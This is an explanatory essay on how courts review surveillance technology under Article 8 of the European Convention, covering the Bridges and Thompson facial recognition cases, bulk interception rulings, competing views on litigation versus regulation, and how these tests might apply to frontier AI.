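# Courts as a check on AI deployment: what legality and proportionality review demands, how fast it works, and whether it fits frontier systems

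## How courts test a technology against rights

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was wise. It has become an important check on new technology because police forces and intelligence agencies often start using a system before any parliament has passed a law about it. In the meantime, a person who objects can ask a court whether the use respects existing rights, and the lawsuit is often the first time an outsider examines the system closely.

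Much of the detailed case law in Europe concerns two technologies, live facial recognition and bulk interception. Live facial recognition software scans the faces of passers-by from a camera feed and immediately compares them with images of people the police are looking for. In bulk interception, intelligence agencies collect large flows of communications, without suspicion against particular people, and then search them. Both technologies are narrower than the general-purpose AI models of 2026, but both use software to sift data about many people in order to find a few. Judges had to assess both under a right that governments agreed in 1950.

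That right is protected by Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 states. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against those states, normally after the national courts have finished with a case. People can also rely on the Convention in UK courts, because the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right.

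### Article 8 in order

Article 8 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, their home and their correspondence. A public authority may interfere with that right only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for one of the aims the article lists. Judges consider these conditions in a fixed order, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* (2024) also follows.

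Courts first ask whether the technology interferes with a right, and for surveillance technology little is needed to show that it does. Software that extracts the measurements of a face interferes with the right to private life even if it discards them a moment later, whereas a police officer who simply photographs somebody in a public street does not. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, its main ruling on bulk interception, the European Court of Human Rights (2021) repeated that merely storing data about someone's private life is an interference, even if the data are in a code that only a few specialists can read.

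The next test, legality, requires the interference to be "in accordance with the law". Holgate and Farbey (2026) set it out carefully in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a challenge to the facial recognition policy of London's police. The measure needs some basis in domestic law. That basis must be accessible, meaning that the authority has published it and an ordinary reader can understand it. It must also be foreseeable, meaning that people can tell when, and on what conditions, an authority may use the power. Finally, the law must protect against arbitrary use. None of this has to come from a statute. Police in England and Wales draw their power to use facial recognition largely from a common law duty to prevent and detect crime, and a force's own published policy can supply much of the detail.

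Most of the argument in court is about discretion. Lord Sumption, a Supreme Court judge whose 2019 formula Holgate and Farbey adopt, wrote that a power must not be so broad that its scope depends in practice "on the will of those who apply it". A broad power can still pass this test. The judges compare two cases on stop and search. In 2010 the Strasbourg court found against the UK over a counter-terrorism power that an officer could use on a hunch, without having to suspect anything. Five years later the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to search for knives and other weapons, which police could use only in a defined area and for a limited time. They had to record their grounds, and the officer had to explain the search to the person. More serious intrusions also require more precise rules, so a court will expect more precise rules for a DNA database than for a folder of photographs.

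If a measure fails the legality test, the European Court of Human Rights can find a violation without examining whether the measure had a legitimate aim or was necessary.

The measure must also pursue a legitimate aim, such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime. The list of aims is long, and governments rarely have trouble finding their purpose on it. The court's guide describes its practice on this point as "quite succinct". Governments sometimes fail, as Romania did in 2009 when it could give no legitimate reason for having let journalists publish pictures of a man in pre-trial detention.

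Courts do the difficult weighing under the last condition, that the interference be "necessary in a democratic society". Since a 1981 ruling, the Strasbourg court has held that "necessary" means more than "useful" or "desirable". The interference must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim.

National authorities make the first assessment of that need, and the court leaves them some room for choice, known as the margin of appreciation. This margin is narrower where an important part of a person's identity is at stake, and wider where European states disagree about the question or where national security is involved. In *Big Brother Watch*, the judges gave states a wide margin in deciding whether to intercept communications in bulk, but a much narrower one in how they ran the system.

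### Proportionality, and how it differs from legality

UK courts break proportionality down into four questions, which they take from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013):

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
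4. Does the importance of the aim, to the extent that the measure will actually contribute to it, outweigh the severity of the effects on people's rights?

Under the wording of the fourth question, evidence about how well a technology performs ought to count, because a system that hardly works contributes little to its aim, however important that aim is.

*Bank Mellat* arose from a 2009 Treasury order that forbade British financial firms to deal with an Iranian bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. Five of the nine judges found the order disproportionate because any comparable bank posed the same risk and the Treasury had not justified singling out this one. The other four thought that ministers deserved wide discretion in such matters and that there were good reasons for not including every Iranian bank. Lord Reed, whose wording of the four questions later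 courts have followed, was one of the dissenters. Judges can therefore agree on the test but disagree on the result, depending on how much weight they give to the authority's judgment.

Legality and proportionality are separate tests, so a measure can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a statute ordered the police to fingerprint every railway passenger and keep the prints for life. The rule would pass the legality test because it would be public and clear and leave officers no discretion, but it would almost certainly fail on proportionality. Now suppose the police fingerprinted only a handful of passengers and deleted each print within a second, but officers chose the passengers as they pleased. The intrusion would be slight, but the practice would still be unlawful because no rule governed whom they chose. Something close to this happened in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief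 Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), where a facial recognition trial failed the legality test although the judges thought its effect on the claimant negligible.

If a measure fails the legality test, the authority can usually keep it by writing better rules, but if it fails the proportionality test, the authority has to make it less intrusive or give it up.

English judges keep the two tests firmly apart, whereas the Strasbourg court tends to examine legality and necessity together in secret surveillance cases, by asking whether there are adequate safeguards against abuse. Nora Ni Loideain, a legal scholar, criticises this in the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand*, a commentary on *Big Brother Watch*, because it is accompanied by gentler scrutiny and a wider margin of discretion for the state. The criticism has some force, since a court that asks only about safeguards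 may never consider whether the state should carry out the surveillance at all.

Other legal systems use similar tests. Under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must be provided for by law, respect the essence of that right, and be necessary and proportionate. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and judges often decide what is reasonable by weighing the intrusion on privacy against the government's need.

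### What a court can order

In judicial review, courts do not decide the merits of a policy. Holgate and Farbey stressed early in their judgment that they were not concerned with whether facial recognition is a good way to police London; that choice belongs to the police and Parliament. The proportionality test brings judges closer to the merits than the legality test does, because they have to weigh benefits against harms, which is partly why they apply it cautiously.

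A claimant who wins may get one or more remedies, which differ greatly in their effect on a working system. A declaration formally states that the authority acted unlawfully. It orders nothing, and relies on public bodies' habit of obeying the law once a court has stated it. If the fault lies in an Act of Parliament, the most UK courts can do is declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, and it stays in force until Parliament changes it. A quashing order is stronger because it deprives a decision or policy of legal effect, as when the Supreme Court quashed the order against Bank Mellat.

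An injunction orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. A court can grant one before it decides the case, which is called interim relief. Since 2022, courts in England and Wales have also had a statutory power to suspend a quashing order until a later date, which gives the authority time to put things right. Courts can also award damages, but in human rights cases they do so only where they think money is necessary to do justice to the claimant, and the sums are often small. Edward Bridges, the campaigner who brought the South Wales case, asked for declarations and damages.

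The Strasbourg court has fewer remedies. It can find a violation and award compensation, but it cannot quash a national law or policy. The state chooses how to comply, and a committee of European governments supervises its compliance.

### How live facial recognition works

The police begin with a watchlist, a set of facial images of the people they are looking for in a given deployment. In the South Wales trial, which began in 2017, a watchlist held between 400 and 800 people, and most of the images were the force's custody photographs. The list included suspects, people wanted on warrants, missing or vulnerable people, and people of possible interest for intelligence. The software measures the features of each face and turns them into a string of numbers called a biometric template.

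Officers then point cameras at a street or an entrance. The software picks out each face in the live footage, makes a template of it and compares that template with every template on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but as the Court of Appeal noted, most systems let the police choose their own. A lower threshold catches more of the people on the watchlist but also produces more false alerts.

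After an alert, an officer first compares the two pictures and decides whether they show the same person. If the officer thinks they do, colleagues nearby may approach the person, ask questions and, where the law allows, search or arrest them.

If a face produces no match, the software immediately deletes the image and the template, and no officer sees them. When there was an alert in South Wales, the force kept the images for up to 24 hours and a report of the match, with the person's name, for 31 days. It also kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days.

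Error rates are easy to misread when a camera scans so many people. In a hypothetical deployment, 50,000 people walk past the camera, and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software correctly flags eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other people, which gives about five false alerts. The police could truthfully report a false alert rate of 0.01 per cent by dividing the false alerts by all the faces scanned, while a critic could just as truthfully report 38 per cent by dividing them by the 13 alerts. If only one wanted person had walked past and been flagged, five of the six alerts would have been wrong with the same software.

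If the threshold in this invented case is raised, the software might wrongly flag only one person in 50,000 but catch six of the ten wanted people. One of its seven alerts would then be false, and it would miss four wanted people. No setting removes both kinds of error, so whoever chooses the threshold decides who is harmed by the errors.

Results have varied between real deployments. On one day in December 2017, the South Wales facial recognition system produced ten alerts on a Cardiff shopping street, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests. At a defence exhibition in the city three months later, it produced one correct alert and police made no arrests. The force may have scanned about 500,000 faces across 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, nearly all of them of people who were of no interest to it.

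### How bulk interception works

The European Court of Human Rights divides bulk interception into four stages but warns that real systems do not always keep the stages separate or follow them in order.

In the first stage, collection, an intelligence agency intercepts the traffic on chosen communication routes, mostly international ones, and may filter out types of material unlikely to be useful. This captures both the content of messages and data about them, such as who contacted whom, from where and with what equipment. These data can reveal more than the content. In bulk, they allow an analyst to map a person's movements and social circle without reading any messages.

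At the second stage, which is mostly automatic, computers search the collected traffic using selectors, which are search terms such as email addresses or keywords. The court calls an email address a "strong selector" because it belongs to an identifiable person, and using one can turn a general search into surveillance of an individual. Agencies also run complex queries. In the UK system that the court examined, when the agency checked traffic only against strong selectors, it immediately discarded anything that didn't match, while traffic awaiting a complex query remained stored for a few days.

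People first become involved at the third stage, when analysts examine what the search has selected. In the fourth stage, retention and use, the agency keeps material, writes intelligence reports and may share them with other agencies at home or abroad. In the UK, the default was to delete selected communications after a few months, though a report that cited them could remain.

The court treats the intrusion as growing with each stage. It considers collecting a message and immediately discarding it a fairly minor interference, and sees the greatest need for safeguards when an analyst looks at a particular person's communications. But Article 19, a free expression organisation that supported the applicants, told the court that collecting and analysing everyone's messages without suspicion is disproportionate in itself, whatever happens to the messages later.

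The other big difference between interception and the police's open use of facial recognition is secrecy. A passer-by in Cardiff could at least have noticed the signs near the van, but people whose email an agency intercepts will normally never find out. Foreseeability requires the law to give the public an adequate idea of when and on what conditions agencies may intercept communications. It does not entitle the people affected to a warning, which would defeat the purpose of the interception. Because people cannot challenge surveillance in court if they don't know about it, the European Court of Human Rights looks for independent supervision that can protect them.

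## Four views of what courts can do about AI deployment

The Court of Appeal ruled on the South Wales facial recognition trial in August 2020. Liberty (2020), the civil liberties organisation behind Edward Bridges's case, called for a ban and announced that the judges had found a breach of privacy rights. SCL, an association of technology lawyers, emphasised the opposite in the title of its report, *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020). Both could cite passages in the judgment, because the judges had faulted the force's rules but not the balance it had struck between policing and privacy.

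People who follow these cases still disagree about what the rulings achieve. Four views recur, and some groups hold more than one. Liberty, for example, goes to court for tighter rules while campaigning for a law that would ban the technology.

### Lawsuits make deployers write rules

Claimants' lawyers start from the period between a technology's arrival and the first statute about it. During that period, the public body using the technology writes the rules that limit its own discretion, and it has little reason to make them strict. But anyone whose face or email the system processes can sue without waiting for a minister to act. If the claimant wins, the body has to stop using the technology or publish rules that a court would accept, and other bodies with the same technology have to take the ruling into account. English courts also expect a public body to follow its own published policy,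 so the body would need a good reason to depart from the new rules.

The argument is strongest when the case comes early. According to SCL, the parties in Bridges's case wanted guidance while facial recognition was still being trialled, before police forces adopted it across the country. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, thought the appeal was important for the same reason, the risk of national use with no limits on police discretion. Liberty said the force would have to halt a trial that had no end date. Liberty's lawyers had also won on data protection and equality law, partly because the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. On this view, a lawsuit can make a deployer carry out checks it skipped.

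A ruling from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg reaches beyond a single country. Privacy International, one of the applicants in the bulk interception case, wrote in *UK mass interception laws violates human rights and the fight continues* that it expected all 47 states then bound by the Convention to review their surveillance laws. The judges had also accepted its argument, disputed by the UK government, that data about messages deserve the same safeguards as the messages themselves.

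A smaller episode from the same litigation may be better evidence of how the mechanism works. During the UK stage of the case, the government disclosed a note about how its agencies obtain material from foreign partners. The two-page note had no heading and did not make clear who had written it or who could change it. The government later put most of its substance into a public code of practice, which Privacy International still considers inadequate.

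Claimants credit even cases they lose with achieving change. In April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the London police's facial recognition policy by Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The group said the case had already led the police to change their policy and had resulted in a payment to Thompson, whom officers had detained after the software misidentified him. The group was then raising money for an appeal, which gave it a reason to present the case as worthwhile. Its claim may be right, but it needs checking against the policy itself.

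If this account of litigation is right, we would expect police forces and agencies to publish narrower rules after a ruling, including forces that nobody sued. We would expect some changes earlier, when a deployer sees a hearing approaching. If deployers instead wrote longer policies and kept scanning the same people in the same places, or more of them, that would count against the account.

### Lawsuits make surveillance respectable

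Other critics of surveillance agree that courts extract rules from governments, but see that as the problem. Duroy and Scheinin (2026) make this case most fully in *National Security as Exception*. In their account of human rights law, a court should first ask whether an interference leaves the essential core of the right untouched, and then apply the tests of legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality in full.

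They argue that in bulk interception cases the European Court of Human Rights now examines only legality. The court assesses the national law under eight headings, from the grounds for interception to review afterwards, and accepts the government's account of the rest. Part of their evidence is how the court uses the word "proportionality". It appears 60 times in the 2021 judgment against the UK and 18 times in the companion judgment against Sweden, but in the court's own assessment it always refers to something national authorities should consider.

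The court described bulk interception as valuable and of vital importance to security, although governments had published little to show that it works. Duroy and Scheinin re-examined the best-known public evidence, six short success stories in a 2015 report by the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. They argue that in at least four of the six, investigators used bulk data to follow up an existing suspicion. That would be a benefit, but the usual reason for collecting everybody's traffic is to discover unknown threats. Their reading rests on redacted summaries, and they present it as plausible rather than proved.

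Duroy and Scheinin also argue that governments can use such a ruling as a set of instructions. A government that provides every required safeguard can present its system as compatible with human rights, whether or not the system achieves anything. National security then becomes, in practice, an exception to privacy rather than an aim that a court weighs against it. Their example is France, where cities including Toulouse were already using software to search camera footage for people, objects and suspicious situations without any legal basis. A 2023 law for the Paris Olympics then provided one. Duroy and Scheinin fear that if the law came before the Strasbourg court, the judges would check only its safeguards.

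In Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Fetishism and Mass Surveillance under the ECHR* (2021), the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute calls this kind of review "procedural fetishism", because courts examine the safeguards but assume that the surveillance itself is effective and proportionate. She called the 2021 judgment a green light for governments. Watt (2021), in *Much Ado About Mass Surveillance*, cites the international lawyer Marko Milanovic for the view that the judgment normalises mass surveillance for decades to come. Watt adds that the court had earlier condemned Russian and Hungarian surveillance laws and insisted on reasonable suspicion against a person, a condition it then held unsuitable for bulk interception. Even the safeguards may be weaker than they look. The Information Law and Policy Centre points out that the court's older list of six safeguards no longer works as a set of minimum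 standards, because judges now make a "global assessment" in which strength in one place may offset weakness in another.

Robert Spano, a former president of the Strasbourg court, and the legal scholar Thomas Kleinlein defend procedural review by connecting it with subsidiarity, the principle that national authorities have the main responsibility for protecting rights and an international court only supervises them. A court that supervises 46 countries cannot redo every national debate about security, but it can check whether a parliament and independent overseers did the work properly, and defer less where they did not. The argument is somewhat stronger for secret surveillance, because judges who cannot see the operational evidence can at least read the rules and ask who enforces them.

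Duroy and Scheinin object to checking procedure only when it replaces the other tests. They also suspect that the court retreated under pressure from Western European governments, which have complained for years that it oversteps its role and have had the margin of appreciation written into the Convention. In their view, the court trusts those governments more than others. It told Hungary to give examples showing that its supervision worked in practice, but did not ask the UK or Sweden to do the same.

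The main evidence against Duroy and Scheinin's thesis is *Podchasov v Russia* (2024), a judgment they discuss at length. Russian law required internet companies to store all users' communications, give the security services direct access and decrypt encrypted messages. The court held that this impaired "the very essence" of the right to private life, and it did not need to weigh the law's benefits to reach that result. Duroy and Scheinin welcome the ruling but have two reservations. The court's reasons included the absence of sufficient safeguards, so a better-drafted law might survive. The losing state was also Russia, and they want to see the same principle applied to a Western European government.

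People who hold this view should expect courts to fault the rules and rarely the technology, and governments to fix the rules and expand the system. A ruling against an established democracy that no safeguards could make its system lawful would be strong evidence against this view. So would safeguards that led an agency to collect or search far less.

Causation is harder to establish. Toulouse began using its software in 2016, five years before the ruling that supposedly encouraged such use, and Duroy and Scheinin accept that the court is not responsible for each state's choices. To show that litigation legitimises surveillance, they would need evidence that governments conduct more of it, or keep it longer, than they would have if nobody had sued.

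### Judges should keep to legality

Advocates of judicial restraint argue that judges should not decide how much privacy a city should give up for safety, because they don't answer to voters, as ministers do, or to elected politicians, as police chiefs do. They also argue that judges know how to read a policy but have no training in running a police operation or an intelligence agency. They therefore think a court should ask only whether the deployer has a legal power and adequate rules.

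Judges often say much the same about themselves, as Holgate and Farbey did. In Bridges's case, the Court of Appeal confined its judgment to how South Wales Police had used the technology so far. According to a law firm's summary of recent cases in New Law Journal's *Public law update* (2026), the Court of Appeal again stressed respect for the executive's role in policy, both in deciding a case and in choosing a remedy.

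Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, argued in April 2026, after his force had won against Thompson and Carlo, that the government and Parliament should enable tools such as live facial recognition rather than over-regulate them. In a statement printed in Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (2026), he said that more than three million faces had passed the cameras in the previous year, with 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. He added that the force had made more than 2,100 arrests with the technology since the start of 2024 and that about 80 per cent of Londoners supported it.

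These are reasons for leaving the choice to the people who run policing and have to account for the results. But Rowley also said that, after the ruling, the question was no longer whether to use the technology but why anyone would choose not to. The judges had expressly left that choice to others, so Rowley was treating a finding of legality as an endorsement, which is what critics of procedural review predict will happen.

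*The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) makes a more general case for restraint. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, defined adjudication by the way people take part in it. Each side is assured a chance to present evidence and reasoned argument, and the judge owes them a decision that reason can defend. A task is unsuitable for courts if nobody could meaningfully take part in it that way. This argument does not depend on the intelligence or training of judges.

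That happens with problems Fuller called polycentric, or many-centred. In one of his examples, a collector had left her paintings to two museums in equal shares. If one museum got the Renoir, it might want the Cézanne less and some other picture more. The proper place for each painting therefore depended on where the others went, and the museums had no single issue to argue. If courts set all wages and prices, they would be too slow, but Fuller thought the greater difficulty was that each decision would have so many effects. A rise in the price of aluminium changes the demand for dozens of other materials, and a rise of three cents affects different people from a rise of five, so the court could not identify the parties until it had decided the case. Fuller compared such problems to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand spreads tension through all the others and a pull twice as hard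 produces a different pattern, especially if a strand snaps.

Facial recognition is partly like this. Suppose a court ordered the police to raise the similarity threshold to spare passers-by false alerts. The police might then miss more wanted people and compensate with longer watchlists or more cameras, and so scan people in streets that were not part of the case. Neither those people nor the victims of an offender the software missed would have been represented in court.

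Fuller did not think this settled the matter, because almost every lawsuit has polycentric elements and the question is when they become too important. For example, in a suit between two parties, a court might hold a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the railway then has to build underpasses along the whole line, the blasting might kill more people than the crossings did. Fuller's partial remedy was for judges to treat earlier rulings as open to revision, so that the law can adapt over a series of cases as side effects come to light. This could give some encouragement to claimants who bring one facial recognition case after another.

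Read strictly, Fuller's argument would rule out much of judicial review, since most decisions by public bodies affect people who are not in court. It is more useful for showing that some questions suit judges better than others. Two parties can argue much more effectively about whether a published rule limits an officer's discretion than about the best combination of thresholds, watchlists and locations. Fuller therefore gives a principled reason for the procedural review that Duroy and Scheinin deplore.

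The argument from democratic mandate is weaker in the cases at issue here, because when Parliament has said nothing about a technology, a court that defers to the police is deferring to the deployer rather than to elected lawmakers. Parliament has also required UK courts, through the Human Rights Act, to decide whether an interference with a right is justified.

If the advocates of restraint are right, deployers should be able to follow the rulings of judges who review only legality, and judges who weigh benefits should make mistakes that others have to undo. The case for restraint would be weaker if courts handled evidence about accuracy and effectiveness competently, or if their deference left a serious wrong in place for years.

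### Parliament and a regulator should go first

*The Ryder Review* (Ryder, 2022) describes a serious wrong that lasted for years. The barrister Matthew Ryder led this independent review of the law on biometric data for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI. A 2001 change in the law allowed police in England and Wales to keep DNA and fingerprints almost indefinitely. The resulting database included children and people who had never been charged, and young Black men were heavily over-represented. The UK courts, up to the House of Lords, failed to see how serious the intrusion was. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the UK in 2008, and Parliament changed the law in 2012.

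Advocates of a statute conclude that somebody has to set the rules before the lawsuits begin. Courts hear only the disputes that people bring to them, which usually concern one deployer and past events. A regulator can inspect without waiting for a complaint, employ specialists, compare deployers and hold them to one standard. A statute lets elected representatives decide whether the technology should be used at all. Courts then enforce the statute, and people can still turn to them if it fails to protect their rights.

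Ryder recommended a statute covering all biometric technologies and both public and private users, with legally binding codes of practice under it. Live facial recognition would have its own code, and public use of the technology would stop until the statute and the code were in force. A national ethics board would advise public bodies and publish its advice. A body that decided to go ahead against the advice would have to explain its decision publicly within 14 days and before deployment. Existing duties under human rights, equality and data protection law would remain, so people could still sue. The companion report *Countermeasures* (Chang, 2022) used research into public attitudes to make the policy case for legislation.

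The review also answers some of Rowley's points in advance. Nearly everyone who gave evidence thought the law was unfit for purpose, and police forces did not know whom to ask for advice about lawful use. Ryder therefore expected clear rules to help those who wanted to innovate responsibly. The review also warned against treating an election victory or a vague measure of public opinion as permission to use intrusive technology.

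William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, made a similar case in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomed the plan in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) for a statute and an independent oversight body, and asked that the body have powers of audit, inspection and compliance. He had watched live deployments and seen that practice differed between forces. Judges who read one force's policy would probably never learn this. He also asked who would decide whether a particular use works well enough to be acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. Scotland already has a statutory code of practice, which Ryder praised in his review, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes independent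 biometrics review in England and Wales*.

The history of the DNA database also counts against this view. The mistake of 2001 was itself a change in the law, made after an outcry over one horrific case, and it took a court to reverse it. Legislators can also be slow. Ryder called for urgent legislation in June 2022, and in November 2026 Webster was still waiting to see the bill.

If this view is right, countries with a statute and an active regulator should have more consistent practice and discover faults before claimants do. Statutes that mainly widen police powers would be evidence against it, as would regulators that learn about problems from court judgments.

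### Where the four views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions, and the record of past cases bears on all of them.

**Substance or procedure.** Critics of procedural review say that courts no longer ask whether surveillance is justified, and advocates of restraint reply that courts should never ask this. Claimants' lawyers accept procedural rulings as long as the resulting rules constrain someone. The informative cases are those in which a court ruled against a deployer that had decent rules.

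A ruling that arrives after the deployer has replaced the system can still set a precedent, but it is a poor check on the system that people complained about. Bridges's lawyers sued while the technology was still being trialled. Privacy International's case, which the group described as an eight-year battle, ended with a ruling on what it calls the UK's "historical" regime.

**Effect on practice.** People who claim victory in a lawsuit often cite new policies, which are easy to count. A better measure is whether police scan fewer people or put fewer names on watchlists, and whether agencies run fewer searches. These numbers should fall if lawsuits produce useful rules, but not if they merely make the practice respectable.

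**Access to facts.** Rowley's figures came from his own force. In the bulk interception case, the UK and Dutch governments argued that interception would be much less effective if they had to justify their search terms to whoever authorises it. If courts cannot test such claims, they have little to weigh, and the arguments for restraint and for an expert regulator both become stronger.

**Fit with frontier AI.** All four views developed around public bodies using narrow-purpose tools. A company that sells a general-purpose model is not normally bound by Article 8, so claimants would need other grounds for suing it. A change to such a model affects millions of unrelated uses at once, which makes Fuller's web of interdependent effects much denser. Ryder found too little evidence about private companies to propose detailed rules for them, and recommended separate research. Critics of procedural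 review also have reason to worry, because the leading AI companies already publish long safety policies that could satisfy a court that asked only for paperwork.

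## What the facial recognition rulings require

Courts have examined the substance of police facial recognition in some cases and only the procedure in others. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force's rules were too loose. In 2026 the judges Holgate and Farbey upheld the Metropolitan Police's rules because they were tight enough, but nobody asked them to decide whether the scanning was justified. The European Court of Human Rights did rule on substance in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), finding it unjustified for Russian police to use facial recognition to catch a man who had carried a cardboard figure onto an underground train.

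### The gaps in South Wales's rules

Edward Bridges lost at first. In September 2019 the High Court held that the Data Protection Act 2018, a national code on surveillance cameras and the police force's own policies together provided enough law to govern the scanning. It added that the policies might improve as the police trial of the technology went on. The Court of Appeal called the idea of revisiting the question later "a little curious", because an interference is either in accordance with the law or not, even if the police are still testing their equipment.

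Since more intrusive measures need more precise rules, the two sides argued about what the technology resembled. The force compared its cameras with ordinary photography and CCTV, while Bridges's lawyers compared them with the storage of fingerprints and DNA. The judges placed the technology between the two. Live facial recognition was new and automatic, and it scanned large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police. Data protection law also treats facial measurements as sensitive, unlike ordinary photographs.

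The judges then checked whether the force's documents established who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. A privacy assessment listed suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges did not object to the first three categories, but the last could cover anyone who interested an officer. A later data protection assessment left that category out, so the force's documents were inconsistent. The operating procedure covered the length of the list and the quality of the pictures, and required officers to record their reasons for including people, but it did not limit whom they could include.

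The force had even less guidance on where it could use the system. Its lawyer could not point to any rule. The nearest thing was a statement that the police had tried the system at "all event types", from music and sporting events to indoor arenas, which did not limit where they could use it next. A commander normally approved each deployment, but a senior officer's approval does not replace a criterion for choosing locations. The judges noted that nothing required, for example, reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be there. They suggested that adequate rules on who could be put on a watchlist might also settle where the system could be used, because the police would usually go where they expected to find those people.

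The ruling requires published criteria for watchlists and locations, and a firm rule that the software deletes unmatched faces automatically and almost immediately. South Wales Police already did this, but the judges considered the deletion crucial and wanted it to be an obligation rather than a description of current practice. Each force may write its own criteria, though the judges thought some national consistency would be prudent.

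The Court of Appeal declined to require further safeguards. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, relied on an EU ruling that generally required a court or an independent body to approve access to stored communications data in advance. The judges replied that the EU ruling was mainly about proportionality, rested on specific EU legislation and concerned covert surveillance, whereas the vans in Cardiff carried signs. In the High Court, Bridges's lawyers had also proposed limiting deployments to places such as airports and large public gatherings, and limiting watchlists to serious criminals at large. Holgate and Farbey later pointed out that neither court considered such limits necessary.

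### Half a million faces and one claimant

The trial had already failed the legality test, so the Court of Appeal did not need to consider proportionality, but it did so because it had heard full argument. By then the dispute had narrowed to the last of the four questions, whether the police had struck a fair balance. Bridges did not dispute that the aim was important or that the cameras served it, and his lawyer made no argument about less intrusive methods.

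The High Court had looked closely at the two deployments that Bridges attended. Both were public, lasted a limited time and covered a small area. The judges gave weight to the two arrests in the shopping street and to the one alert at the defence exhibition, for a woman who had made a false bomb report at the same event a year earlier. The police arrested nobody by mistake, and if the software scanned Bridges at all, it discarded his data almost instantly.

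Bridges's lawyer argued that the judges should also count the interference with everyone else who had walked past. The judges refused for two reasons. First, Bridges had complained about the use of the technology against him and had not challenged a general measure. They accepted that it might have been right to weigh the effect on everyone affected if he had challenged a policy or a statute. Second, they held that the effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and that adding these effects together made no difference because this was "not a question of simple multiplication".

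This second reason is the least convincing part of the judgment. The High Court had counted the benefits for the whole community, including arrests and the detection of a past offender, but the interference with only one person's rights at a time. By that method it would not matter whether the police scanned 50 people or 50 million. A one-minute delay is trivial for any one passenger, but a railway that delays half a million passengers by a minute each takes nearly a year of their time in total. The counterargument is that human rights protect individuals, and a court that hears one person's complaint must decide whether the authorities wronged that person. If tiny interferences simply added up, an ordinary street camera might become unlawful just because the street was busy.

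The Metropolitan Police later took the opposite approach in its own policy, which requires officers to treat a deployment as less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects. Holgate and Farbey repeated the remark about multiplication with approval, but later in the same judgment counted this instruction in the policy's favour.

### Bias in a supplier's software

South Wales Police also broke two statutory duties. One was to assess the risks to people's rights before processing sensitive data. The force had written an assessment, and the Court of Appeal thought some criticism of it unfair, since it discussed privacy and openly stated that the software would process as many people as possible. But the force had assumed that its use of the cameras complied with Article 8, so it had not dealt with the risks of giving officers so much discretion. This breach followed almost automatically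 from the missing criteria, so a force that writes proper criteria has largely remedied it.

The other breach was of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges complained that the force had never found out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though he did not allege that it was. The High Court saw "an air of unreality" in this complaint because there was no firm evidence of bias. The appeal judges rejected that reasoning because the purpose of the duty is to make an authority look for such evidence.

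South Wales Police carried out an initial equality assessment in April 2017 but no later one. In court, the force relied partly on the fact that an officer checked every alert. The judges answered that the equality duty concerns how an authority makes its decisions, and that people also misidentify faces, which is why English judges warn juries about identification evidence.

The force's own figures came from Dominic Edgell, a police constable who had reviewed 290 alerts from deployments up to June 2018. Only 82 were correct. The alerts were false 82 per cent of the time for women and 66 per cent for men, although many of the false alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist with unusually generic features. About 98 per cent of the people in both the correct and the false alerts were white. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

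The judges saw that the racial breakdown of false alerts could not, on its own, show whether the software was biased. Suppose 20,000 white people and 500 black people walk past a camera, and the software produces 40 false alerts for the white group and five for the black group. Nearly nine in ten false alerts then concern white people, yet a black passer-by is five times as likely to trigger one. To detect this, the police need to know who walked past without an alert. South Wales Police could not know because the software had deleted those faces, which protects privacy but also removes data that might reveal bias, so a force has to test the software separately.

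A manager at the manufacturer, NEC, told the court that the faces used to train the software were about equally male and female and came from many ethnic groups, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that this information was not enough to rule out bias. The judges did not resolve the disagreement. They accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse South Wales Police, which could not delegate its duty. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The judges added that such enquiries are, if anything, more important during a trial deployment.

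This duty gives a public body a legal reason to reject a supplier that won't allow testing, and it applies to software other than facial recognition. But the duty is procedural, so a public body that commissions a good test, finds a difference between groups and carefully explains why it is going ahead may have complied. Whether it has discriminated is a separate legal question, which Bridges did not raise.

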